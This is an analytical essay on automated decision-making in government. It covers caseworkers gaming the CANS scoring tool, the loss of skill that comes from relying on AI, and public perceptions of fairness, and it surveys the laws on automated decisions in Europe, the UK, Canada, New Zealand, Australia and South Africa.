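Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, interviewed 43 policymakers and practitioners in Danish government. Røhl found that automated decision-making brought both benefits and harms, and that the harms tended to come about by themselves while the benefits seldom did.

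### Workarounds

The clearest evidence of officials adjusting inputs comes from CANS. The state reused CANS scores to decide how much to pay foster parents, on the theory that a child with greater needs costs more to care for. Staff repeat the assessment every six months, looking at the child's behaviour over the previous 30 days. If foster parents help a child recover, the score falls and so does their pay.

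Caseworkers raised the scores because they worried that a pay cut would lead to conflict with foster parents and disrupt the child's placement. Of the 20 people interviewed, 18 were frustrated by how little room the tool left for judgement, and half said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues and experience how to manipulate it. One supervisor objected that staff were being pressured to manipulate the tool and that doing so exploited children.

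A caseworker who raises a score may be right that a stable home matters more than an accurate form, but the file then wrongly shows that the child isn't getting better. That could mislead a therapist or a researcher testing whether therapy works, and a model trained on such files would learn from false data. If caseworkers could openly override the payment and give a reason, they could protect the placement without misstating the child's needs. Forbidding overrides can make the records less reliable without removing discretion. Australia runs the same risk with its home care assessors.

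The agency's leaders designed 7ei with this risk in mind. They refused to combine its seven scores into a single index because they thought staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to one number. Allegheny kept its formula secret to prevent manipulation, but this didn't entirely succeed. One worker who suspected that the type of allegation affected the score was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly.

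Scores can also differ from what officials think without anyone manipulating them. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared scores from a risk assessment that more than 30 American states had adopted with the notes of caseworkers who used it. The scores often did not match the family's risk as described in the notes. Manipulation could explain some of this, but so could haste or badly chosen questions on the form. The comparison also showed how structured scores that look objective can hide caseworkers' biases.

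### Loss of skill

Officials who stop practising a judgement may lose the ability to catch a model's mistakes. By the time of Kawakami and colleagues' visits, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. Workers also thought they now disagreed with it less and discussed its scores critically less often. But they had partly given up on changing anything, so this could be resignation as much as loss of skill.

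A medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), measured unaided judgement more directly. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. If the fall does reflect lost skill, keeping an official as a safeguard won't be enough unless the official regularly decides cases without the model's help. An agency could withhold the score in a random sample of cases, which would also let it measure whether unaided judgement was getting worse.

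Some tools may build skill instead. Of the 20 people Saxena and colleagues interviewed, 17 thought 7ei helped staff develop expertise, since its scores require a team to discuss a child's history and agree on a plan. The researchers didn't test this, but it makes sense that staff would exercise their judgement more with a tool that requires it than with one that supplies the answer.

### What the public considers fair

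People's views on automated decisions depend on the kind of decision. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults thought it unacceptable to use an automated risk score for people up for parole. Participants in Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) considered an algorithm as fair as a human manager at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. Public employees in Rosanna Nagtegaal's *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions on public employees' procedural justice* (2021) thought automation fairer than a manager for simple decisions such as travel expenses, but less fair for complex ones such as performance evaluations.

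High stakes don't always make people prefer a human decision-maker. *In AI we trust?* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020) presented 958 people in the Netherlands with scenarios from the media, health care and justice. The participants worried about automated decisions in general, but for specific decisions they often rated the machine as highly as a human expert, or higher. These results may differ from Pew's partly because Araujo and colleagues asked people to compare the machine with an expert, while Pew asked only whether the machine was acceptable.

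The outcome people receive also strongly affects how fair they think an algorithm is. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told online workers that an algorithm had decided whether they should get a valuable qualification. A favourable result raised workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness more than describing it as heavily biased against certain groups lowered them. A system that can only approve applications will therefore probably seem fair to most people it decides about, whether or not it is. To learn how fair a system seems to those it disadvantages, an agency would have to survey people who were refused or had to wait.

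In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested how people responded to a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects weren't consistent across the two cases. Either a person or a well-written letter can give such an explanation.

General attitudes to technology are also a poor guide to what people will accept from the state. Haeri, Hartmann and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities*, point out that citizens often can't opt out of a public agency's system, whereas customers can usually go elsewhere. Even so, people who deal with an intrusive agency don't necessarily reject prediction. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), earlier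 research found that families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses. Agencies therefore need to ask about the specific use planned, since someone who would welcome a model used to offer help to new parents may object to one used to send investigators.

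## What the law reserves for a human decision-maker

Legislators wrote many older statutes on the assumption that an official would make each decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a legal decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Governments that want fully automated decisions therefore often need a law that allows them. The test in some of these laws is whether the decision involves discretion. In others it is whether a person took a real part in the decision, or what safeguards the agency provides.

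### Decisions that involve discretion

Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits it and the law leaves the agency neither a choice of what to do nor room to judge whether a vague condition applies. A computer could therefore grant an allowance that the law gives to everyone below an income limit, but it couldn't decide whether to waive a debt that the agency may waive in cases of hardship. Separate, looser rules for taxes and social benefits let a machine decide unless something about the case gives a reason for an official to handle it.

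Statistical prediction fits this scheme badly even where the law leaves no discretion. If the law grants an allowance to people below an income limit, an 85% chance that someone is below it doesn't establish that they are. Predictions are more useful for choosing which files an official should check. Under the German tax code, software may sort tax returns by risk, but officials must examine the flagged returns and a sufficient number drawn at random, and they must be able to select others themselves. The random draw matters most, because it lets officials see cases that the model missed.

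Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, come closer to excluding statistical models. An agency may automate a decision if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the part that does. The computer must follow processing rules that people have written in advance based on the law, so a model that derives its weights from past outcomes doesn't seem to qualify. In most cases the person affected must also be able to request a correction free of charge, and a human must handle the request.

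Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, doubt that discretion can separate the decisions that may be automated from those that need a human. Statutory terms are often open to interpretation even when the law grants no explicit choice, and whoever programs the software has to choose one reading. For example, a programmer has to decide how many nights a week two people must spend together to count as "living together as a couple", even though the term may look purely factual. Galetta and Hofmann would instead have the law set out in some detail what a system may do, and require detailed reasons for each decision, including the data used.

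A test based on discretion gives some protection against officials who sign without deciding anything. German courts can annul a decision if the official had discretion and failed to use it, and the written reasons should show what the official considered. This failure is harder to detect when the official pastes in a standard paragraph. Legislators can also avoid the problem by removing the discretion. Australia's home care rules prescribe the criteria for each funding level, so the official who signs has nothing to decide.

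### Whether a person took a real part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on the last. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the result.

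In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that computing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would be answerable for the score, because the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything.

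The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to an agency whose officials sign off a score. Because of the ruling, Cnaf's ethics working group worried about a score that influences outcomes too decisively. A separate question is whether choosing someone for a check affects them significantly enough for the law to apply. A home visit seems much more likely to qualify than a letter asking for payslips.

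It is also hard to establish how much officials rely on a score, because, like the Dane County judge, they might often have reached the same decision without it. Suppose officials stop payment in 80% of high-scoring cases. The score makes almost no difference if they would have stopped 78% of those cases without seeing it, but it accounts for half of the stopped payments if they would have stopped only 40%. A court that looked only at the agency's log could not distinguish these two situations, because it would see 80% agreement in both.

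Galetta and Hofmann also note that an official who signs a largely automated decision often can't search all the relevant databases again by hand, and wouldn't have time to. Human discretion becomes illusory as a result, even though a person formally decides. The SCHUFA ruling lets a court recognise this, but it doesn't give the official more time. If a score counts as a decision, the government can respond by passing a law that authorises the score with safeguards. The ruling may therefore lead to more public rules about scores without more human judgement.

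#### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Their developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The public body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties should make useful judgement more likely, but they don't require an official to decide each case. They are also open to Green's objection that people often can't do the job oversight policies give them.

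The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act won't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt, which averaged incomes by a fixed rule. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to both written rules and statistical models.

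### Automation with safeguards

The UK moved away from the EU's approach with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. These limits will matter for disability benefits.

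A decision counts as solely automated under the Act if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which should make a quick signature under a score less convincing as evidence of human involvement. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and the safeguards mostly help people who complain, so someone who doesn't realise that a decision was wrong gets no human judgement. The Law Commission of England and Wales is to review automated public decisions, and called creating a legal framework for them "the most significant current challenge in public law", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions*.

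Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy rather than a statute, requires stronger safeguards for decisions with a greater potential impact. It also covers systems that only help an official decide. Before using a system, a federal department answers a questionnaire that produces an impact score as a percentage of the maximum. Scores up to 25% are Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III and above that Level IV. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

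The department can lower the score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, through measures such as consultation and data checks. A system that starts at 55% would then fall from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. These measures may well do more good than a human's hurried approval. But the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, so an optimistic view of the harm can affect whether a person has to decide. Applicants who dispute the immigration department's mild rating of its visa system can at least read the assessment, because the directive requires departments to publish it.

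### New Zealand's benefits law

New Zealand's Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency at the end of May 2026. It received royal assent on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026), and its main provisions took effect on 1 July. Previously, the Ministry of Social Development could automate decisions only on a short list of matters. The new law removes that list and gives the ministry a general power to automate, "with appropriate safeguards", according to the explanatory note in New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*.

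The minister, Louise Upston, argues that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them simple, and that automating those will give case managers more time with clients. In New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), she promises that the ministry will automate only decisions that "are straightforward and do not require discretion". The ministry's own standard is less strict. It allows discretionary decisions to be automated if the manager accountable for the process has removed, reduced or accepted the legal risk (Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*). The standard also covers patterns found by machine learning, although the ministry has said it won't use generative AI for these changes (1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026)).

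The planned uses are fairly simple. According to the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement for the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the system will continue a benefit if the person confirms that nothing has changed, and suspend it if they don't reply in time. It will also process some medical certificates and remove children from a parent's benefit when they turn 18, unless the parent shows that an exception applies. Staff will deal with any changes people report. The ministry will let the system stop payments, whereas New Zealand's accident insurer only lets its software approve claims.

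The Green Party (2026) objects that a computer can't weigh what a family needs this week, or whether the rules suit its situation. But for many of these suspensions, a caseworker would have no more freedom than the computer. If someone on a health-related benefit misses the deadline for new medical evidence, the law requires the ministry to suspend the benefit. The ministry can extend the deadline by up to 40 working days for a good reason, but normally only if the person gets in touch before it passes. Someone too ill to open the ministry's letter is therefore least likely to benefit from this discretion, although a caseworker might have telephoned them before the deadline.

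A simple rule can also produce wrong decisions when the process around it fails. In August 2026 it emerged that the ministry had wrongly suspended some people's benefits under an earlier law on yearly reviews. The Otago Daily Times article *Another bungle over benefits* reports that these people had confirmed their circumstances, but staff were behind in processing the replies, partly because more came on paper than expected. The ministry repaid them and apologised, but couldn't say how many people were affected. Checking whether someone has replied requires no discretion, so a test based on discretion would not have prevented this.

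#### Money, scrutiny and safeguards

CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) argues that a system built to save money will tend to refuse people. According to the disclosure statement, a wider package that includes the bill is expected to save a net NZ$158 million over five years, but only about NZ$20.5 million of that would come from the bill itself, all from the change for children who turn 18. The expected savings give the ministry a reason to count stopped payments as success, though they don't prove that people will lose money they are owed, since some may be receiving too much.

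The charity also complains that the ministry can rewrite the standard whenever it likes, which is partly right. The ministry still approves the text, but the law now requires the standard to cover topics including bias, accuracy, transparency and human oversight, and the ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission before changing it. The Privacy Commissioner welcomed these additions but remained concerned about the general power, and the government's advisers on legislation warned of the risks of such a broad provision. Because of the urgency, no select committee examined the bill.

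CCS Disability Action contrasts this with Europe, where AI used for welfare eligibility must have human oversight. The contrast is weakened by the charity's own description of New Zealand's system as rule-based, since the AI Act largely excludes such systems. PSA (2026), a statement from the country's largest public service union, raises a different worry, that the government is cutting 8,700 jobs in the hope that AI will fill the gap. The union has an obvious interest in those jobs, but the minister's promise of more time with case managers depends on keeping enough case managers.

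The formal requirements for human review are stronger than in many other countries. People who challenge an automated decision are entitled to real human judgement, since a person must review the decision and has the power to correct it and to consider facts the machine didn't use. The standard is less reassuring on bias. If the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce a system's bias, it must add "substantial human involvement", after which the decision no longer counts as automated. An official would then be expected to correct a fault that the system's designers couldn't.

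In *Yorston v Attorney-General*, a 2026 case about errors in an automated criminal record report, New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that such errors are open to judicial review and that the ministry running the system is responsible for its accuracy (Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*). The appeal failed because the issues had become moot. In April, Law Commission (2026) announced that the government had asked for a review of the law on automated decisions. The request came five weeks before the government passed the benefits bill, and the review is still in progress.

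### Australia's disability support bill

The Australian government's 2026 reform bill for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would go further by allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations". The explanatory memorandum, iTnews reports, defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. *Pintarich* helps explain the last phrase. If a decision legally requires a mental process, a computer's output can count as a decision only if Parliament provides for it.

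The NDIS bill is almost the reverse of the German rule, because it would expressly let a machine make the choices that German law reserves for a person. A computer can't weigh a person's circumstances afresh, so in practice someone would have to decide in advance how the discretion applies to each kind of case. The bill's full title includes "Securing the NDIS For Future Generations", which reflects the government's case that the scheme has to remain affordable. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the bill lacks adequate safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review. The bill had not become law when iTnews described it in July 2026.

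By then the government had also asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to make automated decisions fair, accurate and transparent across federal agencies. The royal commission on Robodebt had recommended better legal and ethical rules for such decisions. The Senate had passed a private member's bill to let assessors override the home care tool, but the lower house had not. Parliament was considering this bill at the same time as one that would give computers more discretion.

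The first step in any framework will have to be finding out what agencies already do. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none of those four clearly explained how. Nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. People can hardly ask for a human to review a decision if they don't know it was automated.

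### South Africa's grant case

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with almost no income. Under regulations from 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency automatically checked their bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases treated the results as final. The agency refused applicants who appeared to have an income of more than R624 a month, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). The checks applied written rules rather than statistical predictions, but they relied on the doubtful inference that money received is income. A R700 loan from a relative for a funeral, for example, can look like income.

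The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that the target group was 18.3 million people. These figures come from allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, whose organisation is supporting the challenge as a friend of the court. Changes to the rules and to people's incomes may explain part of the fall.

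The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those on online-only applications and on the bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala found that the online process had an "ulterior purpose" of reducing the number of recipients, and that the authorities had stayed within budget by putting procedural barriers in front of people who qualified (Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026)). The government says the checks are due diligence to avoid paying people in error, and it has also argued that the country can't afford the wider grant.

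In *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, Roberts (2026) reports that the applicants told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. These are one side's figures, but if a third of refusals were mistaken, and wrongly refused people appealed at least as often as others, a working appeal process should have upheld at least a third of the appeals, not 1%. An appeal that only repeats the same check will repeat the same mistake, even if a person signs the result.

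Germany's general test might have allowed these checks, since comparing a figure with R624 takes no discretion. The High Court instead considered whether the process was rational and whether it kept people from a constitutional right. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the grant progressively and increase the income limit with the cost of living. An official at a counter could explain the form and accept a letter about the funeral loan, but that would help only if the official, or someone they can refer the case to, has the authority to override the bank check.

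None of this has changed the system yet. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, and it had not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About eight million people now receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The social development department has finished work on a permanent income support policy, but the treasury insisted that the policy wait for the ruling because the department designed it around the same rules.
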